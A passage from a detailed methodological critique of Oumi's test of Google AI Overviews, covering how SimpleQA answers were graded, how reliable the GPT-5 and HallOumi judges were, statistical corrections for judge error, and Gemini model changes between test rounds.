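Oumi could not see Gemini's input, so it had to assume that Gemini worked from the cited passages. Gemini probably received more, because Google's extra searches and Knowledge Graph can supply information from sources the overview doesn't link to.

Chat assistants that search the web also use pages they don't cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) took claims that no cited page supported and looked for them in the other pages the search had returned. It found support there for a substantial number of them. For ChatGPT, these claims scored almost as well on factual accuracy as claims with a proper citation.

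An overview's links may not show where its answer came from. Agnoli and colleagues graded overviews on health questions against criteria written by physicians. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. They suggest that Gemini may rely mainly on its training, or that it may write the answer first and then look for matching pages, but their data cannot show which explanation is right.

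Webb writes that a third of the claims in the February overviews were hallucinated, by which he means that Gemini's input did not support them. Oumi could not establish that because it did not know the input. It could establish whether the cited passages supported the claims, which is what matters to someone who clicks a link to check an answer.

### What to disclose about the collection

Agnoli and colleagues publish counts for each stage of their collection. For Oumi's February round, Webb gives only the last count, and the figure of 4,326 comes from press reports such as The Decoder's:

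| Stage | Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Oumi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions submitted | 3,611 | 4,326 |
| Google returned an overview | 3,481 | Not published |
| Usable overview text | 3,474 | Not published |
| Sources sufficient for grading | 3,137 (at least one readable page) | 1,609 (every cited passage found) |

A report on such a test should fill in every row for each round and explain each loss, with separate counts for PDFs, links to whole pages, and passages the program could not find. It should also give the accuracy of the overviews the filter removed, the number of retries, and the error rate of the software that read the screenshots.

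The report should state the dates, device, location and language of the searches, and whether the browser was signed in to a Google account. Agnoli and colleagues searched on 16–18 September 2026 with settings for English and the United States, and published their data and code. Webb dates Oumi's rounds only to late 2025 and early 2026 and does not give the device or location.

Testers should also save the cited pages, because a page can change after Google has used it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) computed a checksum for each page, a short code that changes if the content does, to confirm that the pages had stayed the same between runs. If testers publish the screenshots and saved passages with the verdicts, Google can dispute individual verdicts and readers can see who is right.

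## Judging whether an answer was correct

GPT-5 graded the 1,609 overviews that Oumi kept by comparing each one with SimpleQA's reference answer, so it did not have to know the facts or look them up. Most comparisons are probably easy, but some overviews neither give the reference answer nor clearly contradict it.

### Only the answer counts

GPT-5 judged only the answer to the question. According to Search Engine Land, the overview on Dick Drago gave the right age at death but the wrong date, so it counts as wrong if the question asked when he died and correct if it asked how old he was. Checking the age would not necessarily reveal the wrong date, because Drago died on 2 November 2023 at the age of 78 and would have been 78 on any day from 25 June 2023 to 24 June 2024.

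The test left much of the overviews' text unchecked for truth. Webb counts 4,876 claims in the February overviews, about three in each. If one of the three gives the answer, the test checked only whether the cited pages supported the other two, not whether they were true. If 5% of those other claims were false, about one overview in ten would contain an error that GPT-5 did not check for. The share of overviews with no false statements is therefore probably lower than 91%.

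### SimpleQA's grades and the hard cases

SimpleQA's grading rules, which Wei and colleagues published as a prompt for a judge model, have three grades. The examples below are answers to a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | "Wout Weghorst" |
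| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Does not give the full reference answer, but does not contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

Under these rules, a judge should accept a misspelled name, or "Michelle" as the name of Barack Obama's wife. Numbers have to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. If the reference answer is 120k, 124k is correct and 113k is incorrect.

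Haas and colleagues looked for answers that a judge using this prompt grades inconsistently. They had the judge grade each answer ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random, and then read the answers whose grades varied most. Some of these answers were correct but added information or corrected the question. One question asked who governed the Indian state of Assam from February 1949 to May 1949. The answer named the right man, Sri Prakasa, but added that he stayed until May 1950. Other answers gave a number that was close but not exact, such as saying that an astronomer could classify 180 stars an hour when the reference answer was 200.

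The judge also had trouble deciding whether some answers counted as attempts. When asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer, one model replied that it could find no such player in the major databases. Another model was asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, and it replied that the show never gives an exact number but that it was a long time.

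Haas and colleagues rewrote the prompt to deal with these cases. Their judge grades only the part of the text that answers the question and ignores extra details that don't contradict the reference answer. An answer that lists several candidates without giving one as final counts as not attempted. Small counts must be exact, medium-sized quantities can be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%.

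An AI Overview is the sort of long answer that causes these disagreements, but Webb does not publish the prompt Oumi gave GPT-5. Oumi may have used OpenAI's rules, Google's or its own. The choice matters most for questions with numerical answers, which make up 15% of SimpleQA, or about 250 of the 1,609 overviews if the overviews had the same proportion. Allowing ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1-score by 1.9 points when it answered from memory. The effect on overviews is probably smaller, because a system that has found the right page can copy the exact number.

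Webb also doesn't explain how Oumi treated non-answers. His charts show only correct and incorrect overviews, so Oumi either counted non-answers as wrong or left them out. If, for example, 30 of the 137 overviews in the incorrect group gave no answer, Google would have given 107 wrong answers, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer would be 93.2%. Testers should report non-answers separately from wrong answers, because a user who gets a wrong answer may not keep looking for the right one.

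### What went wrong in three overviews

In the overview that gave 1987 instead of 1986 for the Bob Marley museum, Gemini seems to have chosen wrongly between sources. The Decoder reports that the overview drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Google had found pages on the right subject, but they were weak or disagreed with each other. Any judge can easily mark this answer wrong, because one year contradicts the other.

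The AI Overview named the Neuse as the river west of Goldsboro, but the reference answer was the Little River. The overview misread a good source, so finding better pages would not have prevented the error. The error is easy to grade if the judge sticks to the reference answer, but a judge that relied on its own memory might accept the Neuse, which also runs past Goldsboro.

The Yo-Yo Ma overview is harder to classify. Gemini again failed to use a page that Google had found, but this time it falsely said there was no record of Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. If the question asked for the year of his induction, a judge had no year to compare with the reference answer.

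OpenAI's prompt has examples that could support either grade in this case. It grades "I don't know" as not attempted, but a statement that Barack Obama has no children as incorrect. Haas and colleagues added examples to their prompt so that judges would consistently grade evasive answers as not attempted. The Yo-Yo Ma overview might therefore count as not attempted under Google's rules. But the Times had good reason to list it as an error, because a user who believed it would conclude that Ma was not a member.

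### How reliable the judge was

Google complained that the study "uses one AI to grade another", in a statement quoted by Ortiz. But Haas and colleagues at Google also used an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to score models on SimpleQA Verified, and Webb notes that the practice is standard in the field, including at Google. The error rate of Oumi's judge matters more, but Oumi has published very little about it.

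Webb writes that a person checked a small sample of the verdicts by hand, and that Oumi used the resulting error rates in a statistical model to calculate a range for its results. He doesn't publish the range or an error rate for the verdicts on correctness. He gives figures only for HallOumi, from a sample of 25 overviews. If Oumi also checked 25 verdicts on correctness and found no mistakes, the judge's true error rate could still be as high as 11%, which is more than the share of overviews it marked wrong.

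It is unclear which model's judgements the person checked. Webb names GPT-5 as the correctness judge in his description of the test and in a diagram, but his passage on hand checks refers to "the judgements of GPT-4". This is probably a slip. If it isn't, the person may have checked a different model from the one that produced the published figures. The Decoder and Ortiz name HallOumi as the model that checked accuracy, but Webb's account is more reliable because he was describing his own company's work.

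The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 could matter where a reference answer is wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen judge models questions from four datasets, first with the right reference answer and then with a deliberately wrong one. A good judge should follow the reference answer in both cases. With the right reference answers, GPT-5 gave the expected verdict 97.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset and the kind of wrong answer used. With the wrong ones, its rate fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. GPT-4o, a later model in the GPT-4 family, was nearly as good as GPT-5 with the right reference answers, but on one set of science questions its rate fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with the wrong ones. The weaker judges often rejected an answer that matched the reference because they had learned a different one.

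GPT-5 probably followed the reference answer nearly every time, because most of SimpleQA's reference answers are right and few models will have reliably learned facts this obscure. Even so, if GPT-5 graded with 97.6% accuracy, it would have misjudged about 39 of the 1,609 overviews, which is a large number compared with the 137 it marked wrong.

OpenAI's own checks show why a small error rate in the judge can have a large effect. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers from language models and disagreed with the judge on only two. But when a human trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, 15 of the 56 answers that the judge marked wrong were correct. Both results are consistent with the judge rejecting about 1.6% of correct answers. The trainer was right about 96% of the time, so those mistaken rejections made up a large share of the few answers marked wrong. GPT-4o, working from memory,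 was right only 38% of the time, so nearly all the answers the judge marked wrong were wrong.

AI Overviews are like the human trainer in this respect. If GPT-5 rejected 1.6% of the correct overviews, about 24 of the 137 overviews it marked wrong were correct.

Judges that see only reference answers also tend to be too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested several graders on 998 answers to trivia questions and real Google queries, and had people research the facts for 400 of them. A judge that had to choose between correct and incorrect accepted 2.7% of the wrong answers but rejected 19.8% of the correct ones, many of which were missing from the list of reference answers or newer than the list. SimpleQA's questions each have one answer that doesn't change, so GPT-5 should have rejected far fewer correct answers. But it was probably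 still too strict, which would make Google look slightly less accurate than it is.

Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the judge a short note of facts from Wikipedia. They looked up the facts using only the question, so the answer being tested could not influence what they found. With the note, the judge rejected only 8.2% of the correct answers but accepted 7.3% of the wrong ones.

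### The margin on 91%

Webb's chart shows 630 overviews that were correct and fully supported, and 842 that were correct but had at least one unsupported claim. That makes 1,472 correct overviews out of 1,609, or 91.5%.

The sampling margin is calculated with a standard formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of overviews. It gives 1.4 percentage points, for a range of about 90.1% to 92.9%. This margin covers only chance differences in which questions were sampled. A wrong reference answer or a mistaken verdict can push the result outside the range, and adding more questions of the same kind would not correct those errors.

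OpenAI estimates that 3% of the reference answers are faulty, which would be about 48 of the 1,609 in the test. If each of those led GPT-5 to mark a correct overview wrong, they would account for about a third of the 137 overviews marked wrong, and the true accuracy would be 94.5%.

That is the most that a 3% fault rate could explain, and the real effect is almost certainly smaller. For an ambiguous question, such as one about the distance between two cities, the overview may happen to use the same interpretation as the trainers and be marked correct. Where good sources disagree, it may follow the source the trainers used, which was often Wikipedia. And some overviews are wrong whether or not the reference answer is faulty.

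Faulty reference answers can also hide errors. Gemini may copy a mistake from the web that the trainers also copied, and GPT-5 will then mark the overview correct because it matches the reference answer. If 24 of the 48 faulty questions led GPT-5 to mark a correct overview wrong, and 12 led it to mark a wrong one correct, the true accuracy would be 92.2%, less than a point above the measured figure.

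The limit of a third depends on the 3% estimate, which may well be too low. At a fault rate of 5%, about 80 questions would have a fault, and these could in principle explain more than half of the errors. The only way to find out is to have people research the 137 questions. One person could do this in a few days, and the results would have given the Times a direct reply to Google's complaint about the benchmark.

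### Correcting the result for the judge's mistakes

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can correct the overall score without finding each mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It uses four quantities:

- θ is the true share of correct answers, which the tester wants to know.
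- p is the share that the judge marks correct.
- q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.
- q₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects.

The answers that a judge marks correct consist of the correct ones it accepts and the wrong ones it lets through:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected accuracy:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Oumi has not published q₁ or q₀ for its correctness judge, so the rates below only illustrate how the formula would change its 91.5% figure.

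| Correct answers accepted (q₁) | Wrong answers rejected (q₀) | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 91.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 91.6% |
| 98% | 95% | 93.0% |
| 95% | 95% | 96.1% |

The corrected accuracy depends far more on q₁ than on q₀, because correct overviews are about ten times as common as wrong ones. Lowering q₁ by one point raises the corrected accuracy by about one point, while lowering q₀ by one point reduces it by about a tenth of a point. At this level of accuracy, the raw score is too low unless the judge accepts wrong answers at more than about ten times the rate at which it rejects correct ones.

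To estimate q₁ and q₀, people have to grade some of the same answers as the judge, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a judge accepted 98% of correct answers and rejected 95% of wrong ones, and a tester estimated those rates from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the margin on Oumi's corrected result would be about 3.1 points either way, more than double the sampling margin. With 1,000 correct answers instead of 100, it would fall to about 1.7 points. A correction based on a few dozen hand checks would therefore make the result less certain overall.

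A simpler method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't use q₁ and q₀. People grade a random sample of the overviews, and the tester adjusts the judge's score by the average difference between the human verdicts and the judge's. If people graded 200 overviews and found four that the judge had wrongly rejected and one that it had wrongly accepted, the tester would raise the judge's score by 1.5 points, from 91.5% to 93.0%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this method gives a narrower margin of error than the 1978 formula from the same human grades. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it can mislead when the hand-graded answers differ from the rest, for example because they contain a larger share of wrong ones.

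A tester who compares two systems should measure the judge's error rates separately for each. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models on biology questions, using judges that were much better at grading one model's answers than the other's. When he applied one set of error rates to both models, the corrected result put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Oumi's judge was surely far better than Fiedler's, but Gemini 2's overviews may be easier or harder to grade than Gemini 3's, so a tester would need to check answers from both October and February by hand.

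For a system that is right nine times in ten, it is most efficient to check the two kinds of verdict at different rates. The tester has people research every overview the judge marked wrong and a random sample of those it marked correct, then works out what share of each group is truly correct. Oumi could, for example, check all 137 overviews marked wrong and 200 of the 1,472 marked correct. If 40 of the 137 were actually correct and two of the 200 were actually wrong, the corrected accuracy would be 93.1%, with a margin of error of just under two points.

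Checkers should look up each fact themselves, as Feng and colleagues had their checkers do. If they only compare the overview with SimpleQA's reference answer, they will catch GPT-5's mistakes but repeat any mistakes OpenAI made in that answer.

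## Checking whether the cited pages support the answer

A correct overview can still link to pages that don't contain the answer. To find out how often that happens, Oumi used a model called HallOumi++ to compare each overview with the passages Google had linked to. The claim that about half of AI Overviews are untrustworthy is based on the model's results.

### How HallOumi reaches a verdict

The public version of HallOumi takes the sources, the user's question or instruction, and the answer to be checked. In Oumi's example on the model's download page, the sources and the answer are already split into numbered sentences, and HallOumi judges the answer one sentence at a time.

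Suppose an answer begins "Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1986", and a source contains the sentence "The family opened the house as a museum in 1986." HallOumi should mark the claim as supported and point to that sentence. If the answer then calls the museum Kingston's most popular attraction, and the source has nothing about visitor numbers, HallOumi should mark the second claim as unsupported and explain what is missing.

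Each verdict comes with a confidence score, which lets users decide how strict to be. Someone who wants to catch every unsupported claim can flag any claim that HallOumi is less than 90% sure about, but will then also flag more claims that are supported. Webb doesn't say what cutoff, if any, the test used.

HallOumi is a small model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Oumi made it by further training one of Meta's Llama models on examples of supported and unsupported claims. Oumi also released a faster version, the classifier, which it describes as a yes-or-no system. The classifier estimates how likely a claim is to be unsupported, without giving reasons.

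Oumi wrote at the launch of HallOumi that it had designed the tool "to not make any assumptions" when judging a claim. That suits a law firm checking a contract summary, but it can be too strict for an encyclopedia-style answer. If an overview mentions that Kingston is in Jamaica and the linked passage doesn't, a strict checker will reject the claim, although few readers would want a source for it.

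According to Webb, the unreleased HallOumi++ has labels for such cases, including "inferred" and "common knowledge". For example, a reader would have to infer that Dick Drago died at 78 from a page that gives his dates of birth and death but not his age.

Webb's charts have only two categories, supported and unsupported, so Oumi must have sorted the finer labels into those two. He doesn't explain how. If "inferred" and "common knowledge" counted as unsupported, some of the failures are trivial. Oumi could easily show how many by publishing the number of claims with each label.

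### True claims and supported claims

An answer to the Bob Marley question can be true or false, and the cited page may or may not support it. This table shows all four combinations, using made-up passages. The correct year is 1986.

| | The linked passage backs the year | The linked passage doesn't back it |
|---|---|---|
| Overview gives 1986 (true) | "The house became a museum in 1986." | "Tours leave every hour and last 75 minutes." |
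| Overview gives 1987 (false) | "The museum first opened in 1987." | "The house became a museum in 1986." |

GPT-5's verdict determines an overview's row, and HallOumi++'s verdict determines each claim's column. Because the two checks are separate, a wrong year copied from a cited travel blog passes the support check. This may be the most misleading combination for careful readers, who click the link and find the wrong year apparently confirmed. If an answer is correct but unsupported, they can't confirm it from the link and have to search again.

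The right-hand column combines cases where a passage doesn't mention the claim with cases where it contradicts the claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* has examples of both. One overview said that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of the cited pages mentioned. Another described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, although a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A contradiction is much stronger evidence of an error than the lack of a mention, but Oumi's published results don't separate the two.

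### The February results

Webb reports these totals for the February round:

| Result | Overviews | Share of 1,609 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

Of the 1,472 correct overviews, 57% had at least one unsupported claim. Press reports gave the figure as 56%, which matches Webb's chart of the 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds. The chart also shows that this share rose after October.

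Webb also counts individual claims. HallOumi++ found support for 67% of the 4,876 claims in the February overviews. Only 39% of whole overviews passed, mainly because a single unsupported claim is enough to fail one.

If ten overviews make three claims each and 20 of the 30 claims are supported, the share of supported claims is 67%, but the number of fully supported overviews depends on where the ten unsupported claims fall. If each overview has one, no overview is fully supported. If they are all in four overviews, the other six are fully supported. If they are scattered at random, about three overviews are fully supported.

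In the real overviews, unsupported claims clustered to some extent. HallOumi++ rated about 68% of the claims in correct overviews as supported. If the unsupported claims were spread at random, about 32% of three-claim overviews would be fully supported, but 43% of correct overviews were. Some overviews probably stuck closely to the linked passages, while others made several claims that went beyond them. Differences in length would also produce part of this gap, since a one-sentence overview has only one sentence that could be unsupported.

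Longer overviews have more chances to include an unsupported claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* split each overview into about 13 small claims on average and found support for 89% of the claims, but only 41.9% of the overviews were fully supported. The share of fully supported overviews is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many claims each overview contains and what counts as one claim. Oumi's pipeline checked sentences, so a sentence with two facts could fail if either was unsupported.

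Webb's figures also show that unsupported claims in correct overviews made up 29% of all claims, or about 1,410. The 842 correct overviews that failed therefore averaged 1.7 unsupported claims each, and they typically had only about three claims in total.

HallOumi++ rated about half of the claims in the wrong overviews as supported, a lower share than in the correct ones. Some of those supported claims were presumably true background facts, and others may have been wrong answers copied from an inaccurate page. Webb doesn't report how many of the 137 wrong overviews were fully supported. Readers could use that number to judge whether an answer is more likely to be right when it appears on the linked page.

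### What the word "untrustworthy" leaves out

Only the 39% of overviews that were both correct and fully supported meet Webb's definition of trustworthy, so 61% do not. But the title of his article puts the untrustworthy share at 50%, which seems to be rounded from the 52% that were correct but had an unsupported claim. If so, the title leaves out the overviews that gave a wrong answer.

The word "untrustworthy" is also too broad for what Oumi measured. Someone who asks when a museum opened and sees the overview called "untrustworthy" will probably think the year may be wrong, or at least that the source doesn't give it. In 842 of the 979 overviews that failed Webb's definition, the answer matched SimpleQA's. In an unknown number of those, the linked passage also contained the answer, and the unsupported claim was about something else.

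The most useful figure for that reader would be how often the linked passages supported the answer itself. Oumi must have had the data, since HallOumi++ gave a verdict on every sentence, but Webb doesn't give the figure. If the sentence with the answer was supported as often as the others, the figure would be about 68% of correct overviews. It may have been supported more often, because Google's systems look for pages relevant to the question. The published counts establish only a minimum of 43%, the share of correct overviews in which HallOumi++ accepted every sentence.

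In another way, Webb's definition is too generous, because an overview can count as fully supported while making a false background claim that also appears on the linked page.

The 52% figure is the share of answers with at least one claim that the linked passages don't support.

### The sites Google cited

Neither judge model assessed the quality of the sources, so a Facebook post and an encyclopedia article counted equally if they contained the claim. According to The Decoder, Google cited 5,380 sources in the test, with Facebook the second most common site and Reddit the fourth. Google cited Facebook in 5% of the correct answers and 7% of the incorrect ones.

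Facebook's second place is less alarming than it sounds, because Google spreads its citations over so many sites that a small share is enough for a high rank. If those percentages describe the February overviews, Facebook appeared in about 84 of them. With one Facebook link in each, that would be less than 2% of all the links. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the most cited site, YouTube, had only 5.5% of the links, and Facebook came third with 3.7%.

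Oumi's filter may also have changed the ranking. A YouTube video usually has no passage of text for a link to highlight, so the filter would probably have discarded an overview that cited one. Facebook would then move up the ranking even though Google had not cited it more often.

Facebook was cited in 7% of wrong overviews and 5% of correct ones, a gap too small to show that Facebook links are associated with wrong answers. Seven percent of the 137 wrong overviews is about ten. At the 5% rate, the number would have been about seven, and a difference of three could easily be chance. Even a larger gap wouldn't show that Facebook caused the errors, because Google may cite Facebook when a fact is so obscure that few better pages mention it, and such facts are harder to get right.

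Some Facebook pages are reliable sources. A small museum's own page, for example, may be the best source for its opening date. A tester judging sources has to look at who wrote the page as well as which site hosts it.

### The linked passage and the rest of the page

Oumi gave HallOumi++ the passages that Google's links pointed to, not the full pages. A passage can be as short as a sentence, and the support for a claim may be just outside it. For example, if a link highlights "It opened to the public in 1986" and the previous paragraph names the museum, a person reading the page can tell what "it" refers to, but a strict checker given only the highlighted sentence may not be able to identify the museum.

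The support may also be on a page that Google found but didn't link to. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a document that Google published in November 2026. According to Google, the model writes its response and then links to pages that support it. Google's systems also consider the screen layout and the diversity of sources when choosing which links to show, so a page that supports a claim can go unlinked because another link fits the layout better. Google may have changed this process in the nine months after Oumi's February round.

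One can still argue for checking only the passage, because Google chose to send readers there and many won't search a long article for the fact they were promised. But anyone who wants to know whether Gemini made a claim up also needs to know if the article supports it further down.

Oumi could have answered both questions, because its program had already downloaded the pages. Rechecking the roughly 1,600 unsupported claims against the full pages would have separated those with support elsewhere on the page, which would point to badly placed links, from those with none, which would point to more serious problems. But full pages are harder to check, because a model has to find one relevant sentence among hundreds.

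### Oumi's hand check of 25 overviews

HallOumi++ can label a claim unsupported when the passages support it (a false alarm) or supported when they don't (a miss). False alarms make Google look worse and misses make it look better, so a tester needs to know both rates.

A person checked HallOumi's verdicts on 25 accurate overviews and found, according to Webb, "0% false positive judgements, and about 3% false negative judgements". Webb doesn't define "positive". In hallucination detection, it usually means that the software has flagged a hallucination. If Webb uses it that way, HallOumi raised no false alarms but missed a few unsupported claims, so the true share of unsupported claims would be slightly higher than Oumi reported. If "positive" instead means "supported", the 3% are false alarms and the true share would be slightly lower.

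Twenty-five overviews are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If they were of average length, they contained about 75 claims, so a 3% error rate would mean about two mistakes. With two mistakes in 75 claims, the true rate could be as high as 9%. It could be even higher, because claims in the same overview share passages and a model that misreads one passage may get several verdicts wrong.

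The sample contained only accurate overviews, so it doesn't show whether the verdicts on inaccurate ones were right. Webb also writes that the experiment used HallOumi++, but his account of the hand check names HallOumi, which may be shorthand. He doesn't say whether the checker saw the model's verdict and explanation before deciding. People tend to go along with a plausible explanation, so checkers should judge the claim before seeing the model's verdict.

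The original HallOumi had a much higher error rate than 3% on Oumi's published benchmark, which has 2,089 examples, each with a document, a response and a label. Oumi reported a balanced accuracy of 74.8% for HallOumi. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a model accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of the other models that Oumi tested, scored 67.3%.

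A balanced accuracy of 74.8% means that the rates of false alarms and misses average about 25%. If the hand check is representative, those rates averaged less than 2% for HallOumi++, the model Oumi used on AI Overviews. Some improvement is plausible, because HallOumi++ is newer and short passages are easier to check than long documents. Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong, since a language expert who reviewed 760 of its claims agreed with the labels on 94.5% of them. Still, 25 overviews are weak evidence for such a large improvement. Webb writes that Oumi "rigorously benchmarked" both models, but he gives no benchmark score for HallOumi++.

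### An outside check on 100 statements

A team at Northwestern University tested a public version of HallOumi on AI Overviews, in its study of health questions. Two people judged 100 statements from the overviews against the cited pages, and Agnoli and colleagues compared their verdicts with HallOumi's:

| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 51 | 16 |
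| People: unsupported | 3 | 30 |

HallOumi's results matched the people's judgments on 81 of the 100 statements. It rejected 16 (24%) of the 67 statements that the people considered supported. It was much better at spotting unsupported statements, and accepted only three of 33.

This sample is also small, and the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 35%. One person judged 60 of the statements and another judged the remaining 40, so no statement was judged twice. But even the low end of that range is well above 3%, and this HallOumi erred by being too strict.

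The result doesn't transfer directly to Oumi's test, because Agnoli and colleagues used a compressed version of the classifier that could run on an ordinary graphics card, not HallOumi++. It read full pages in overlapping chunks and accepted a statement if at least half of its factual sentences had support. Their health questions were also longer and more complicated than SimpleQA's. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the error rate. Oumi's newer model, reading short passages about simple facts, probably made fewer mistakes, but nobody outside the company can check how many fewer.

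### How small error rates grow

The rule that one unsupported claim fails the whole overview also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Take an overview with three claims, all of them supported. To pass, it needs three correct verdicts. If the judge wrongly rejects a share f of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that it wrongly fails the overview is:

1 − (1 − f)³

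A false-alarm rate of 3% gives 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. At 15%, the judge would wrongly fail 39% of such overviews.

| False-alarm rate per claim | One claim | Three claims | Five claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 9% | 14% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% |
| 24% | 24% | 56% | 75% |

These rates allow a rough correction of Oumi's result, assuming that every overview had three claims and that no unsupported claim was marked as supported. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, about 690 overviews would be correct and fully supported instead of 630. The share would rise from 39% to 43%, which would hardly change Oumi's finding. With a rate of 15%, the number would be about 1,030, or 64%. Most overviews would then meet Webb's definition of trustworthy, so his title would be wrong.

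The 24% false-alarm rate from Northwestern doesn't fit Oumi's data. If HallOumi++ had that rate, nearly all the correct overviews would have been fully supported, and it would have accepted about 76% of their claims. It accepted only 68%. So either its false-alarm rate was lower or its mistakes were concentrated in some overviews, which would reduce the number it wrongly failed. In both cases, many correct overviews had unsupported claims.

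The share of individual claims that are supported is less sensitive to the judge's false alarms. Under the same assumptions, it would rise from 67% to 69% at a false-alarm rate of 3% and to 79% at 15%, while the share of trustworthy overviews would rise by 25 points. A tester who isn't sure how accurate the judge is should therefore lead with the share of supported claims. Oumi and the newspapers led with the figure for whole overviews, which depends most on the judge's accuracy, even though nobody else could test the judge.

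People could check the overview figure by reading only the rejected claims, because an overview fails if at least one of them is really unsupported. A random sample of 200 of the 842 correct overviews that failed would contain about 340 rejected claims. If the checkers confirmed at least one unsupported claim in 150 of the 200, the estimate would be about 630 real failures among the 842, or 39% of all 1,609 overviews instead of 52%, with a margin of error of about three points either way. The checkers would also have to read a sample of the 630 overviews that originally passed, to look for unsupported claims that were missed.

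*Measuring Google AI Overviews* offers a good model for such a check. Its researchers picked 20 verdicts for each of their five labels, so that rare labels got as much scrutiny as common ones, and two people judged every claim independently. Their final verdicts matched the model's in 98 of 100 cases, and in the other two, the model's verdict was too favorable. The sample was no larger than Northwestern's, but readers can see which kinds of verdict were wrong and in which direction.

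## Comparing the October and February rounds, and the change of Gemini model

Webb sums up the two rounds in the heading "Gemini 3 is more accurate but less trustworthy than Gemini 2". Google changed the model between October and February, but it is hard to show that the new model caused the different results, because Oumi had only two rounds to compare and Google also changes other parts of its search engine.

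### Which Gemini models wrote the overviews

In March 2025 Google began using Gemini 2.0 for harder questions in American AI Overviews, starting with coding, advanced maths and searches that include images, according to Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode*. In May 2025 it brought a custom version of Gemini 2.5 to overviews in the United States, according to Google's *AI in Search*. If Oumi searched from the United States, its October round probably tested Gemini 2.5. Digital Today names that version, while Webb and The Decoder write "Gemini 2", probably as shorthand for the whole generation.

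Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, after Oumi's first round. Google said at the launch that it would soon use the new model for the hardest AI Overview questions from paying American subscribers. It then edited the announcement to cover only AI Mode, its separate chat-style search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Powered By Gemini 3 Pro For Complex Queries* (2026). On 16 January 2026 Google announced the change for AI Overviews, for complex questions in English from paying subscribers. On 27 January it made Gemini 3 the default for overviews worldwide, according to Google's *Just ask anything*.

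Google did not say whether this default was Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3 Flash. The Decoder guessed Flash, and Google's other announcements support that guess. Google had made Flash the default in AI Mode in December, and in mid-January it still reserved Pro for complex questions from paying subscribers. Unless Oumi searched from a paid account, Pro probably generated few or none of the February overviews.

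Each round may also have included overviews from more than one model. According to Digital Today, Google says it chooses a model based on the type of query and sometimes uses a lighter one to save time and money. Ortiz writes that in October, Gemini 2 answered "the most complex questions", which doesn't tell us which model answered the rest. Each SimpleQA question asks for a single fact, so Google's software may well have treated them as simple. "Gemini 2" and "Gemini 3" are therefore best read as names for whatever model or models Google was running in October and February, respectively.

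| Announced | Model | Use in AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 | Harder questions, United States |
| May 2025 | Custom Gemini 2.5 | United States |
| **October 2025** | | **Oumi's first round** |
| 16 January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Complex questions in English, paying subscribers |
| 27 January 2026 | Gemini 3 | Default worldwide |
| **February 2026** | | **Oumi's second round** |
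| 12 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Hardest questions |

In May 2026, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default in AI Mode but named no new model for AI Overviews, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*. Google brought Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search in November. The upgrade also lets Search draw on a wider range of websites and present more of its answers as images and tables, according to Sood (2026) in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*. Because of these changes, anyone who repeats Oumi's test today will be testing a different product.

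### The same 158 questions in both rounds

The reported rise in accuracy, from 85% in October to 91% in February, is based on two different sets of questions, because most of the questions with an overview that Oumi could grade changed between the rounds.

A change in the mix of questions can raise accuracy even if no answer improves. Suppose Google answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 75% of the time. If half of October's overviews answered hard questions, overall accuracy would be 85%. If a fifth of February's did, accuracy would be 91%.

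When Google introduced Gemini 2.0, it said it would show overviews more often for the kinds of questions the new model handled. Gemini 3 may also have changed which questions get overviews.

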